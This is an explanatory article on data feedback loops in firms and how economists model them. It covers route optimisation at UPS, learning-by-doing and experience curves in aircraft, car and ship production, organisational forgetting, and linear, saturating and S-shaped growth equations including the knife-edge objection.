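# Data feedback loops in firms and how economists model them

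## What a data feedback loop is

In a data feedback loop, a firm's activity generates data, the data makes the firm more productive, and the higher productivity leads to more activity and so to more data. Economists use the idea to explain why some firms outgrow their rivals and to work out what a firm's data is worth. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) treats this data as a by-product of each sale.

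"Data" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. In its handbook for the 2025 System of National Accounts (the international rules for measuring economies), the UN Statistics Division counts information as data only if it comes from observing something, is recorded and stored digitally, and brings an economic benefit when a producer uses it.

### The links of the loop

Suppose a company delivers parcels in one city. Its vans make trips (activity), and a handheld device notes where each van stopped, when, and for how long (recording). The company keeps those notes instead of wiping the devices every night (storage). A person or program works out from them that the bridge jams after four o'clock and that one office block always takes twelve minutes (analysis). The planner then sends the van over the bridge at two (a changed decision), and the driver delivers more parcels per hour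 (higher productivity). The company can now cut its price or promise narrower delivery times, so shops give it more parcels (more activity), and the extra trips produce more records.

*The Missing Value of Firms' Data* (Balsinde, 2025) summarises a talk in which Veldkamp, an economist at Columbia University, distinguished between raw data, structured data and knowledge. Firms pay data managers to turn raw records into structured data, and analysts to turn structured data into knowledge that someone can act on.

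A company needs more than a map to plan its delivery routes. The length of a good route depends on where the customers are, and the company has to estimate the pattern of demand from data. According to *Traveling Salesman Tardiness* (2026), a company with a poor estimate risks missing its delivery times. Drivers' past routes also hold knowledge that no map has. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) used 6,112 routes driven by Amazon drivers, each with 50 to 250 stops. They trained a model on the order in which drivers visited the zones of a route, and used a standard route-finding program to order the stops inside each zone. The contest scored each entry by how far its routes differed from the drivers' routes, with zero as a perfect match. The method scored 0.0374. An existing neural network trained to find short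 routes, without learning from drivers, scored 0.11 on the training routes. The drivers' records therefore contained something that a program could learn. The contest did not measure cost, so its scores can't be used to tell whether the learned routes were cheaper to drive.

UPS, the American parcel carrier, built a full-scale data feedback loop. In 2003 it launched a system that combined its package data, which became the base for ORION, a program that gives each driver an optimised order of stops every morning. UPS (2016) reported that ORION used more than 250 million address data points and was expected to save 100 million miles of driving a year. *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, an entry by INFORMS, the professional association for operations research, gives an estimated cost of $250 million and savings of more than $320 million by December 2015. These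 figures come from the company and from the association that gave it a prize for the project, so they call for some caution, but the savings are too large to dismiss.

### Where the loop breaks

Every link can fail, and one failure is enough to stop the loop.

A firm may never record what its workers know. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, the processes that UPS improved with data modelling and smart labels had relied heavily on memorisation and on what workers happened to know. A driver can use local knowledge, such as where a bridge is, to drive a good route, but the planner at the next depot doesn't have that knowledge, and the firm loses it when the driver retires.

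Many businesses seem to store data without analysing it. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, a UK government survey of 4,450 businesses, 86% handled digitised data, but only 25% of those analysed it to generate new insights or knowledge. The share was 69% among large businesses and 24% among sole traders. In a related survey, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)* (2026), 72% of businesses that handle digital data said they analyse it. The difference probably comes from the wording, since a shop that totals its weekly sales is analysing data without generating new insights. In the same study, only 46% of businesses with digital data agreed that analysis supports their decisions, and 38% that using data had made their processes more efficient or saved money. Firms that analyse their data reported such gains more often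 than firms that do not (47% against 14%), but they may also have been better run already, and the study does not test whether analysis caused the gains.

Good records and a good algorithm also gain a company little if its workers don't follow the resulting plan. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) used records of 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai to predict travel times, computed the fastest routes and compared them with the routes couriers took. Couriers tended to pick the nearest next stop, even where that made the whole route slower. Based on the predicted travel times, their routes took 91% longer than the fastest ones on average, and 54% longer at the median. The study had no information on which navigation tools the couriers had, so it doesn't show that they ignored advice. It also compared routes only on travel time, so a detour to catch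 a customer at home would count as inefficient.

Finally, better decisions may bring no extra business. Suppose the delivery company works for a single retailer under a fixed contract. Better routes save fuel, the owner keeps the money, and next year the vans carry as many parcels as before. Data has raised productivity, but there is no loop. The published case for ORION reports miles, fuel and dollars saved, but does not show that UPS won more parcels as a result.

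### The basic terms

*Productivity* is output per unit of input, for instance parcels delivered per driver-hour. A *stock* is an amount held at a given moment, such as the trip records on the company's server tonight. A *flow* is an amount added or lost per period, such as the records that arrive this week.

Data also goes out of date as roads change and customers move. Suppose the company adds 1,000 trip records a week and 2% of its stock becomes useless each week. While the stock is small, the company loses fewer records than it adds, so the stock grows. At 50,000 records, it loses 1,000 a week, as many as it adds, and the stock stops growing. This level is called the *steady state*. If the company permanently doubles its trips, the stock grows again and settles at 100,000.

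*Elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 10% more stored data raises parcels per hour by 0.5%, the elasticity of productivity with respect to data is 0.05. Multiplying the elasticities of a loop's links gives a quick measure of its strength. If each 1% of extra productivity brings in 2% more parcels, then 10% more data raises productivity by 0.5%, which brings in 1% more parcels and, in time, about 1% more data. This loop is weak because it returns only about a tenth of the original increase in data. A diagram of arrows would show the loop but not its strength.

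An input has *increasing returns* when each extra unit adds more than the one before it, and *diminishing returns* when each adds less. A second driver who lets the company open a new district may add more than the first, but a tenth driver in the same district adds less than the ninth.

A good is *non-rival* if many people can use it at once without using it up. A van can serve only one street at a time, but every driver in the fleet can use the note about the bridge, and so can a competitor's drivers if the competitor gets hold of it.

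### Telling the loop apart from other causes of growth

A growing company collects more data whether or not the data is useful to it. Trips, records, profits and staff skill all rise together, so a chart of productivity against data will slope upwards even for firms that never use their data. One way to isolate the effect of the data is to imagine removing the records, leaving everything else the same, and to ask how much of the improvement would disappear.

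Delivery offers an unusually clean case of improvement that would survive. *Economies of scale* are falls in cost per unit as output rises, and route geometry produces them with no learning at all. The proofs in *On-Demand Delivery from Stores* (2021) draw on a theorem from 1959 about the shortest tour through many randomly placed points:

$$\text{distance per customer} \approx \beta\,\frac{\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

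Here *A* is the area served, *n* the number of customers and *β* a constant. Going from 100 customers to 400 in the same city halves the driving per customer because the customers are closer together. A company that deleted all its data every night would get the same gain. An outsider who saw a company's costs fall as its records accumulated could easily credit the data for savings that came from customers being closer together.

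*Network effects* arise when a service becomes more valuable to each user because other people use it. On an app that matches shops with freelance couriers, for example, more couriers mean shorter waits, which attract more shops, which attract more couriers. If the app lost its entire trip history, it would still be about as useful, since the couriers would still be there. This network effect is hard to distinguish from a data feedback loop only if the app also learns from those trips to improve its matching for everyone.

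With *reinvested profit*, the company earns money, buys vans and earns more. This is also a feedback loop, and it often runs alongside a data loop. Giving the same sum to a similar company with no records would distinguish the two. If that company grew just as fast, the money caused the growth.

*Deliberate research* differs in where the knowledge comes from. Suppose the company hires two mathematicians, who devise a faster routing method and test it on imaginary towns. The method would be just as good if the company had delivered half as many parcels, so the company's own activity did not generate the improvement. In a talk summarised by Balsinde, Veldkamp similarly distinguishes data, as a tool for reducing prediction errors, from a technology or a patent. Real projects mix research with data from the company's own activity. UPS's first routing algorithms did well in the laboratory but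 were hard to use in practice. The company rethought its approach and then tested ORION in the field for about three years. Some of the savings come from the address data and some from the researchers' work, but the published totals do not separate them.

### Two forces that pull against each other

Non-rivalry gives large firms an advantage that economists recognised long before anyone spoke of a data economy. Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, studied firms that can buy information about how to produce, and showed that this alone can create economies of scale, even where physical production has none. This is because a firm pays for a finding once and can apply it to any volume of output. Suppose a traffic study costs £50,000 and saves 5p a parcel. A company with a million parcels a year just recovers its money in the first year, while one with ten million saves £500,000.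 Better information therefore makes it worthwhile for a firm to grow, which in turn makes it worthwhile to buy even better information. In Wilson's examples, the two effects together mean that there is no size at which the firm should stop growing.

Real firms do stop growing, and one reason may be the time people need to process what they know. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, modelled that limit and found that sharing information favours large organisations, while delay in processing it puts them at a disadvantage.

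In Wilson's model, a firm buys its information. In a data feedback loop, a firm also produces information by operating, so the company with ten million parcels both gains more from each finding and has ten times as many trips to learn from. *Data and Markets* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) therefore credits Wilson with one part of the loop, that large firms grow because they benefit more from data.

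Diminishing returns work against this loop, because the first observations provide most of the predictive value. A planner can learn from a week of trips that the bridge jams after four. A second week makes the planner surer, and the two-hundredth changes nothing. The larger company has ten times the records but may know hardly more about the bridge than its small rival, though it applies that knowledge to ten times as many parcels. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a firm already knows. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the loop can dominate while data is scarce, but diminishing returns take over in the long run.

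## Learning by doing and the experience curve

Economists studied a similar loop, based on experience rather than data, long before firms kept large digital records. *Learning by doing* means productivity gains from accumulated production experience. A company that has built a thousand aircraft usually needs less labour to build the next one than a company that has built ten. Recent models of data borrow much from this theory and are also hard to prove.

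### From aircraft to economic growth

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He found that the labour, materials and overheads per plane fell as *cumulative output*, the total number built so far, rose. According to Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, Wright's estimates led engineers to accept a "20 percent learning curve", on which every doubling of cumulative output cuts the inputs per plane by 20%. If the tenth plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the twentieth takes 80,000 and the fortieth 64,000.

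Wright was more careful than many who came later. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright did not call his result a learning curve. Wright offered three explanations for it, of which only one clearly involved the organisation learning. The other two were equally consistent with ordinary economies of scale. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, built its business around the result, which it branded the "experience curve". In 1968 it asserted that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output, "without limit". A client who believed this had good reason to pursue market share early, because the firm with the most cumulative output would have the lowest costs.

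Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, brought learning by doing into the theory of economic growth in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, published in 1962 and reprinted in 1971. The growth models of the 1950s had shown that more machines alone could not explain the rise in output over two centuries, so technical progress had to explain the rest. But those models treated progress as a function of time, as Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, so it arrived each year whatever firms did. Arrow instead made progress a result of economic activity.

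Arrow measured experience by cumulative gross investment, meaning all the machines firms have ever installed. Each new machine incorporates what people have learned by the time it is built, so it needs fewer workers than the last one to produce the same output. Arrow chose machines over units of output because workers who repeat one task soon stop improving at it, while a new machine changes the workplace and gives them something new to learn. Investment adds to experience, experience raises output per worker, and the extra output funds more investment. How fast this loop makes an economy grow depends on the size of one exponent in the model. Arrow also assumed that the lessons spread to every firm, so a company that invests receives only part of the benefit it creates.

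Part of Arrow's evidence came from a steelworks at Horndal in Sweden. According to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, the owners paid for little beyond repairs for 15 years from the mid-1930s, yet output per worker rose by about 2% a year. This evidence supports the general idea of learning by doing better than it supports Arrow's model, in which a plant that installs no new machines should not improve.

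### The formula

The *experience curve* relates cumulative output to unit cost, labour hours or defects. Its usual form is

$$y = aQ^{-b}$$

Here *Q* is the number of units made so far, *y* is the cost, hours or defects of the latest unit, *a* is the value of *y* for the first unit, and *b* sets the speed of improvement. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln y = \ln a - b \ln Q$$

so a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line with slope −*b*. The exponent is also an elasticity: 1% more cumulative output lowers *y* by about *b* per cent.

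Suppose a tenfold rise in cumulative output halves a factory's defects. Then $10^{-b} = 0.5$, so *b* is about 0.30. Doubling cumulative output leaves $2^{-0.30}$, or 81%, of the defects, a cut of about 19%. Researchers call the share left after a doubling the *progress ratio*. Wright's 20% curve has a progress ratio of 80% and a *b* of about 0.32.

Figures from different studies are not always comparable. Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, but later studies mostly use the cost of the latest unit. On a 20% curve, the latest plane in a long production run takes about a third less labour than the average.

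The formula produces fast gains at first and slow ones later, because each doubling of cumulative output brings the same percentage improvement. A factory that makes 1,000 units a week needs one week to go from 1,000 to 2,000 cumulative units, but 100 weeks to go from 100,000 to 200,000. Taken literally, the curve also keeps falling toward zero. The value of *b* varies from case to case. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of more than 200 studies in which learning rates differed widely, even between plants that used similar processes to make similar products.

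### One year in a car plant

A curve fitted to costs does not show how the improvement happens. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied this using detailed records from a major carmaker's assembly plant, covering one production year and nearly 200,000 cars. For each car, the plant's computer system had logged several hundred operations, with the time of each and any problem that arose. The carmaker had just redesigned the model, rearranged the line and organised the workers into teams, so the plant was in many ways starting afresh. Its tools and layout then stayed essentially fixed for the year, which makes it unlikely that big new machines produced the gains.

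In mid-August the plant recorded about 70 defects per car. Over the next eight weeks this fell by 70%, to roughly 20, according to the study's detailed results, although the figure in its introduction is more than 80%. By the end of the year there were around 10 defects per car. The best-fitting *b* was 0.28 in the weekly data and 0.30 in the daily data, so the worked example above describes this plant fairly well. Cumulative output rose a hundredfold in those eight weeks, and two tenfold increases should halve defects twice, a fall of 75%.

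Levitt and colleagues used the carmaker's inspections of 15 to 20 finished cars a day to check whether workers had simply stopped reporting faults as the novelty wore off. The inspectors' average fault score fell by about 70% in eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest.

Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift had fewer defects than the first from the outset, by about 5–10% on average over the year. This suggests that skill was not held mainly by the first-shift workers, since the new workers would otherwise have started with a high defect rate, as the first shift did. The second shift was probably also less experienced, because workers with seniority tend to choose the first shift, as Chad Syverson told Chicago Booth.

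Introducing new versions of the car raised defect rates. Production of a second variant began 17 weeks after the first, when defects on the first had dropped by 85%. The second variant started with far more defects than the first had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. The third variant never caught up, averaging about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, against about 8 for the others. Each launch also disrupted production of the existing variants. Defects on the first variant rose by almost 30% while the plant was working up to full production of the third, probably because that work took people away from fixing other problems.

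So the plant's knowledge was specific to the car, but much of it was not held by the workers. Two other findings support this. First, about a fifth of the stations on the line produced roughly 90% of the defects early in the year, and stations that had many defects on the day shift tended to have many on the night shift too, even though different people worked there. Second, defects rose only slightly when more workers were absent. If absences had stayed at the level of the plant's better weeks, average defects would have been only about 1% lower.

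The knowledge had become part of how the plant worked. When a team had trouble with an operation, it wrote the problem on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers came round and agreed on fixes with the team, such as moving the tools at a station or changing the order of operations. These fixes stayed in place after the workers who had found the problems went home. In the version published in 2013, Levitt and colleagues wrote that workers were an important conduit for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge.

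The computer system also played a part by reading the torque that a wrench applied to a bolt, prompting workers to answer questions about an operation, and alerting them to defects that needed attention. The study does not isolate the effect of the stored data, so it cannot show whether there was a data feedback loop. The system ran all year, and there was no similar plant without one to compare. The best-documented route for learning was the whiteboard, but a note in marker pen is not data under the UN handbook's definition, which requires digital storage. Managers may well have used the computer records to decide which stations to visit, but how much they would have missed without them is unknown.

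### Is experience the cause?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart of cost against cumulative output does not prove that experience lowered the cost. Suppose that better machine tools, invented elsewhere, cut the cost of a product by 10% a year, and that its makers learn nothing from their own work. The falling price attracts customers, and cumulative output doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 19% with each doubling, so the figures fit an experience curve perfectly, with a *b* of about 0.30.

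*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) distinguishes several problems that this example combines. Lower costs can raise output, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of costs on output. Other sources of progress, such as inventions in another industry, may also cause cost reductions that are attributed to experience. Researchers can add a time trend to the statistical model to account for progress that would have happened anyway, but they can't reliably separate this trend from experience when output grows at a steady percentage rate, because the logarithm of cumulative output then rises almost linearly with time. Lafond and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Thompson let costs depend only on time and chance. The usual methods still found an effect of experience as long as lower prices raised sales.

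The answer matters to governments deciding whether to subsidize a technology. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, gives the example of solar panels, whose cost has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the number installed. If installation causes the fall, a subsidy makes later panels cheaper for everyone, but it only increases the number installed if the fall has another cause, as in the machine tools example.

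The evidence from the car plant holds up fairly well against these objections, though it covers only one plant in one year. Once Levitt and colleagues controlled for cumulative output, defects rose slightly with time, so the gains depended on making cars and not just on time passing. Because managers might speed up the line when defects were low, the researchers also used one shift's output to predict the other's experience, and found similar results.

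Unrecorded investment is harder to rule out, and the classic case is the Liberty ship. Between 1941 and 1945, 16 American shipyards built 2,580 cargo ships to one standard design. Labour hours per ship fell by 12–24% with each doubling of a yard's output, and for decades economists treated this as some of the cleanest evidence for learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found from archival records that both the design and the yards had changed, contrary to what economists had assumed.

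At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days. The fastest took 406,000 hours and 31 days. Earlier researchers had measured a yard's capital by counting its building berths, and that number hardly changed. Thompson found that the original plans for Calship's berths and buildings accounted for only a third of its investment. The rest came later and paid for bigger cranes, prefabrication buildings and welding equipment. These purchases followed new government orders, such as those after Pearl Harbor, and do not seem to have come from lessons learned in the yard. Investment and cumulative output rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.91 in logarithms) that researchers could easily attribute the effects of investment to cumulative output.

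The Liberty ships also varied in quality. Some welders, who were paid bonuses for speed, laid loose metal in a groove and welded over the top. More than 15% of the fleet later suffered serious cracks, and at Calship the ships built with the least labour were the most likely to crack. But Thompson calculated that allowing for the cracks never changed the labour figures by more than 3% of their starting level, far less than the effect of capital.

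Thompson concluded in a draft that almost nothing remained for learning to explain after accounting for these causes. This conclusion is too strong, because the calculation treats the whole gain over the first twenty ships, a 45% fall in hours, as a result of the unfinished state of the yard, although people had the most to learn on those ships. It also uses cumulative output to correct for errors in the investment figures, which amounts to assuming that experience has no effect of its own. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson made a more moderate claim in the version published in 2001, that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the gain came from capital. Thornton and Thompson later studied 57 types of ship and found that yards could learn a good deal from each other's production, though the result depended on how they measured it.

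Research and development can also account for cost declines that appear to come from experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted experience curves to 221 chemicals from one large American company and then asked its staff why some costs had fallen faster than others. The products with the steepest curves were those on which the company had run specific projects, particularly research on the production process. Experience had not generally prompted or guided that research. But products with high past sales also had high expected sales, which made research on them more worthwhile. Cumulative output therefore predicted falling costs even though it did not produce the knowledge that lowered them.

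Lafond and colleagues avoided several of these problems by studying wartime production. Battlefield needs drove the demand for weapons, so falling costs had little influence on how many the army ordered. Production also soared and then collapsed, which made it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped steeply by the next spring, yet the labour per car kept falling along a nearly straight experience curve. Experience and a general time trend each explained about half of the fall in costs across 152 monthly series on labour, cost figures for more than 500 products, and indices of contract prices.

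The averages hide large differences between products. The study also can't separate what workers learned on the job from research or other efforts that grew with output. A detailed history of the plant that built the B-17 bomber points away from experience as the cause, since productivity there stopped growing when production slowed. Still, the wartime data make it hard to argue that experience curves are only an illusion. Experience, or something that grows with it, probably had about half the effect that a naive curve would suggest.

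### Forgetting and transfer

The standard formula gives a plane built twenty years ago the same weight as one built last month. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple proposed a version in which experience wears away:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

*E* is the stock of experience at the start of month *t*, *q* is the previous month's production, and *δ* is the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* equals 1, the firm forgets nothing and *E* is cumulative output. Argote, Beckman and Epple found signs of *organisational forgetting*, where *δ* is less than 1, in wartime shipbuilding. The delivery company's stock of trip records follows the same kind of equation.

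Benkard tested the idea on the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year. Labour hours per plane followed an ordinary experience curve up to the 112th plane, falling to about one-sixth of the hours the first plane took. They then rose, which an ordinary experience curve can't explain because cumulative output never falls. Benkard considered a strike, economies of scale and the cost of changing the production rate, but only forgetting explained the rise well. The estimated *δ* was 0.96 a month, so only 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end of it.

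A firm that forgets at this rate and builds at a constant pace reaches a steady state with a stock of experience worth 25 months of production, and its costs stop falling. If its output then halves permanently, its experience eventually halves too, and Benkard's estimates of the learning rate imply that the labour per plane would rise by roughly 55–65%. Lost orders can therefore make a firm less efficient, so the loop can also run in reverse.

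This can happen even if no individual worker forgets anything. Aircraft production depends heavily on manual skill, and Lockheed often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. A union agreement made the problem worse by letting senior workers take over the jobs of junior ones, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

Levitt and colleagues' estimates imply that the car plant lost 3–7% of its experience a week, much faster than Lockheed, even though knowledge held in the assembly line should be lost more slowly. This is weak evidence, because the weekly estimate is too imprecise to rule out no forgetting at all, and allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit of the curve. Egelman and colleagues found no forgetting in ten years of weekly data from a maker of high-technology components. They list several studies that found substantial forgetting and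 others that found little or none, so the rate seems to vary with the organisation.

Experience also often transfers poorly between products and between sites. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of it carried over between the standard L-1011 and a shorter version built on the same line. The share would presumably be lower for two entirely different aircraft. In the components factory, Egelman and colleagues found that knowledge passed readily from older to newer generations of the main product, and that making several generations at the same time raised productivity. They found no significant transfer between that product family and the factory's other goods, and extensive customisation for individual buyers lowered productivity. Argote, Beckman and Epple found only mild transfer between wartime shipyards.

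### How data differs from experience

A firm can keep, copy and sell data more easily than experience. Lockheed lost its mechanics' skill when they left, but a carmaker's file of torque readings stays on the server when workers leave. If the carmaker opens a second plant, it can send a copy there the same afternoon, though someone at the plant still has to interpret the readings. The carmaker can also sell the file and keep using it, whereas to sell experience it would have to lend out its staff or part with the factory.

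Records also let people answer questions that nobody had in mind when the records were collected. The car plant kept its logs to control quality and comply with safety rules. Because each entry included the car's identification number, Levitt and colleagues could later match the logs with repair claims from dealers. They found that each defect recorded during assembly was associated with about 48 cents more in warranty payments, a figure that even an experienced line worker could not have supplied from memory. At that rate, the year's improvement was worth roughly $28 a car, or $5.4 million in total.

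This difference affects how economists can model experience and data. Economists can't observe experience directly, so the older models use cumulative output or investment as a proxy, and a firm's own experience then follows automatically from what it has made. A firm's stock of data has no fixed link to its output, because a firm can make cars without recording any data, or buy a rival's records without ever having made a car.

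## Linear and non-linear equations for the loop

A firm's stock of data has no fixed link to its output, so modellers have to assume one. They choose how much data the firm collects for each unit it produces, and how much more it produces when it has more data. They usually assume that data collection rises in proportion to output. The shape of the link from data to output then largely determines whether the firm in the model grows for ever, levels off or gets stuck.

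### Three meanings of "linear"

People use the word "linear" for three different relations.

Productivity is linear in data if, for example, every extra 1,000 trip records lets the delivery company deliver one more parcel an hour, whether it already has a thousand records or a million. A chart of productivity against data then shows a straight line.

Productivity can also be linear in logarithms, as on the experience curve. The equation is then a power function, $A = kD^a$, where *A* is output, *D* is data, *k* is a constant and *a* is the elasticity of output with respect to data. With a fixed workforce, output and productivity rise together, so *A* can stand for either. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the data always raises output by about 7%. On ordinary axes, the curve flattens as data grows if *a* is between 0 and 1.

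Finally, the stock can grow in proportion to its size: $D' = gD$, where *D'* is the change in *D* per period. This equation is linear, but the stock grows exponentially, like money at compound interest.

These differences are easy to miss in a verbal argument. Young (1993) pointed out in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* that most models of learning by doing make productivity either a linear function of experience, as Robert Lucas did in 1988, or a log-linear one, as Arrow did. Both forms let experience raise productivity without limit, though the gains slow down in the log-linear form. To cap the gains, the modeller needs a *saturating function*, which rises towards a ceiling.

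### The loop as an equation

In these symbols the loop becomes

$$D' = zA(D) - dD$$

Here *A(D)* is the output the firm produces with its current stock of data, *z* is the data it collects per unit of output, and *d* is the share of the stock that becomes useless each period. So the firm gains *zA(D)* of data each period and loses *dD*, and the steady state is where the two are equal. The delivery company's stock of trip records followed the same equation, but the company's output did not depend on its data, so it had no loop.

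The numbers in the examples that follow are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose *z* is 1, *d* is 0.2, and output is linear in data:

$$A = 10 + bD$$

The firm produces 10 units with no data, and each unit of data adds *b*. The loop equation becomes $D' = 10 + (b - 0.2)D$, so the stock of data levels off if *b* is below 0.2 and grows at an increasing rate if *b* is above 0.2.

When *b* is 0.1, each unit of data brings in 0.1 units of new data per period, while the firm loses 0.2 of each existing unit. The stock of data settles at 100 and output at 20, double what the firm could produce without data. When *b* is 0.3, each unit brings in more data than the firm loses, so output grows indefinitely, at a rate that approaches 10% per period.

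The linear model is very sensitive to *b* near the border at 0.2. Below that value, output settles at $2/(0.2 - b)$, which is 20 when *b* is 0.1, 200 when it is 0.19, and 2,000 when it is 0.199. An economist who estimates *b* at 0.19, give or take 0.02, can conclude only that the firm's output will either settle at about seven times its starting level or more, or grow without limit.

### A curve that flattens

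Now suppose that output follows a saturating function instead:

$$A = 10 + \frac{40D}{D + 100}$$

The firm still produces 10 units with no data, but it can never produce more than 50, however much data it collects. One reason to expect a ceiling is that more data cannot improve a forecast that is already perfect.

While the firm has little data, each unit of data adds about 0.4 to output. An analyst who fits a line to those early observations gets $A = 10 + 0.4D$. Since 0.4 is twice the loss rate, the line predicts that output will grow without limit, reaching about 1,080 after 20 periods. On the true curve, output is about 35 after 20 periods and settles at about 36, with a data stock of about 178. The analyst measured the early slope correctly but wrongly assumed that it would stay the same.

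Young used history to argue that learning from experience has a ceiling. If experience alone could raise productivity for ever, technology should have improved fairly steadily for as long as people have made things, but it stood still for very long stretches. Europeans harnessed horses for millennia with a strap that choked them, and all their experience of ploughing and carting did not lead them to a better harness. The Avars brought one when they invaded in the sixth century. Young concluded that any one technology offers a limited amount to learn, and built a model in which inventors keep opening up new technologies, each with its own ceiling. Growth can then continue even though learning within each technology runs out. The same could be true of data. A delivery company might learn all it can about routes from its trip records, then make further gains by using them for something new,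 such as pricing.

### A curve with a threshold

An S-shaped curve starts almost flat, becomes steep and then flattens again. It suits a firm whose first few records are of little use, because it needs a fair number before any pattern shows. Take

$$A = 2 + \frac{40D^2}{D^2 + 10{,}000}$$

with *z* and *d* as before. New data now equals losses at three levels of the stock: about 13.7, exactly 50, and about 146.

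Suppose the firm starts with 49 units of data. It loses slightly more data than it collects, so its stock shrinks, its output falls, and it collects even less. Its stock ends up at 13.7 units, and it produces about 2.7 units of output. If it starts with 51, it collects slightly more than it loses, and its stock climbs to 146, producing about 29 units of output. The two firms have the same technology and customers, and their starting stocks differ by two units of data. The small firm is in a *data trap*, meaning it has too little data to grow and is too small to generate more. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive an S-shaped flow of new data for a firm that enters a market of established rivals.

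A one-off purchase of data can get a firm out of the trap if the purchase is big enough. If a firm with 13.7 units buys 30 more, it stays below the threshold of 50 and the advantage wears off. If it buys 40, it passes the threshold and keeps growing without further purchases. A linear model cannot produce this result because new data and losses are both straight lines, which cross at most once, so there is at most one steady state. The saturating curve in the previous example also crosses the line of losses only once, so a ceiling alone does not create a trap. There must also be a range in which returns to data increase.

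### Three growth regimes

Economists who study growth often drop the loss term and ask how fast a process speeds up or slows down. If data never goes out of date and output is a power function of data, output follows

$$A' = cA^p$$

where *c* is a constant and $p = 2 - 1/a$. The exponent *p* is below 1 if the elasticity *a* is below 1, equal to 1 if *a* is 1, and above 1 if *a* is above 1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, $cA^{p-1}$. It falls as output rises if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* is exactly 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

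The table shows output for three values of *p*. In each case, output starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1, so growth begins at 10% a year.

| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With *p* at 0.5, growth has slowed to 5% a year by year 20, but output still has no upper limit. With *p* at 1.5, output reaches infinity in year 20. No firm can do that, so the equation must stop describing the firm before then, when the firm runs out of customers, staff or electricity.

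With losses included, the stock levels off if *a* is below 1 instead of growing slowly without end, because losses rise in proportion to the stock and new data rises less than proportionally. If *a* is exactly 1, the stock grows or shrinks at a constant rate, depending on whether *zk* or *d* is larger. If *a* is above 1, a stock that starts above a certain threshold grows ever faster, while a smaller one shrinks towards zero.

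### The knife-edge objection

Steady exponential growth therefore requires *p* to equal exactly 1. Economists call this a *knife-edge case*, a result that holds only if a parameter has one exact value. They have argued about this requirement since they first added learning by doing to growth theory.

In the simplest version of that theory, the level of technology is $K^\lambda$, where *K* is all past investment and *λ* is the elasticity of technology with respect to it. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, distinguishes two cases. In Arrow's model *λ* is below 1, and if the population grows at rate *n*, output per person grows in the long run at

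$$\frac{\lambda n}{1 - \lambda}$$

With *λ* at one third and the population growing 1% a year, this comes to 0.5% a year. With a constant population it is zero, so learning alone cannot sustain growth.

The other case, in which *λ* is 1, goes back to Paul Romer, an American economist whose work in the 1980s revived growth theory. Growth continues forever even with a constant population, and a government that corrects firms' tendency to underinvest can permanently raise the growth rate, not just the level of output as in Arrow's model. These results depend entirely on the exponent *λ* being exactly 1.

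The linear model works only if returns to capital are exactly constant. Economists had already noticed that growth cannot sustain itself if returns diminish even slightly. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Robert Solow, whose own growth model had dominated the field since the 1950s, showed that the linear model also fails if returns increase slightly. Suppose a country invests 10% of its output, its capital is worth about one year's output, and output is proportional to capital raised to the power 1.05. A 20% increase in capital then raises output by a little over 21%, which is so close to proportional that economists might be unable to detect the difference. Yet the country reaches infinite output in about 200 years.

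Assuming that the explosion is a million years away doesn't solve the problem, because by Solow's formula the exponent would then have to be about 1.00001, which nobody could tell apart from 1. Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck".

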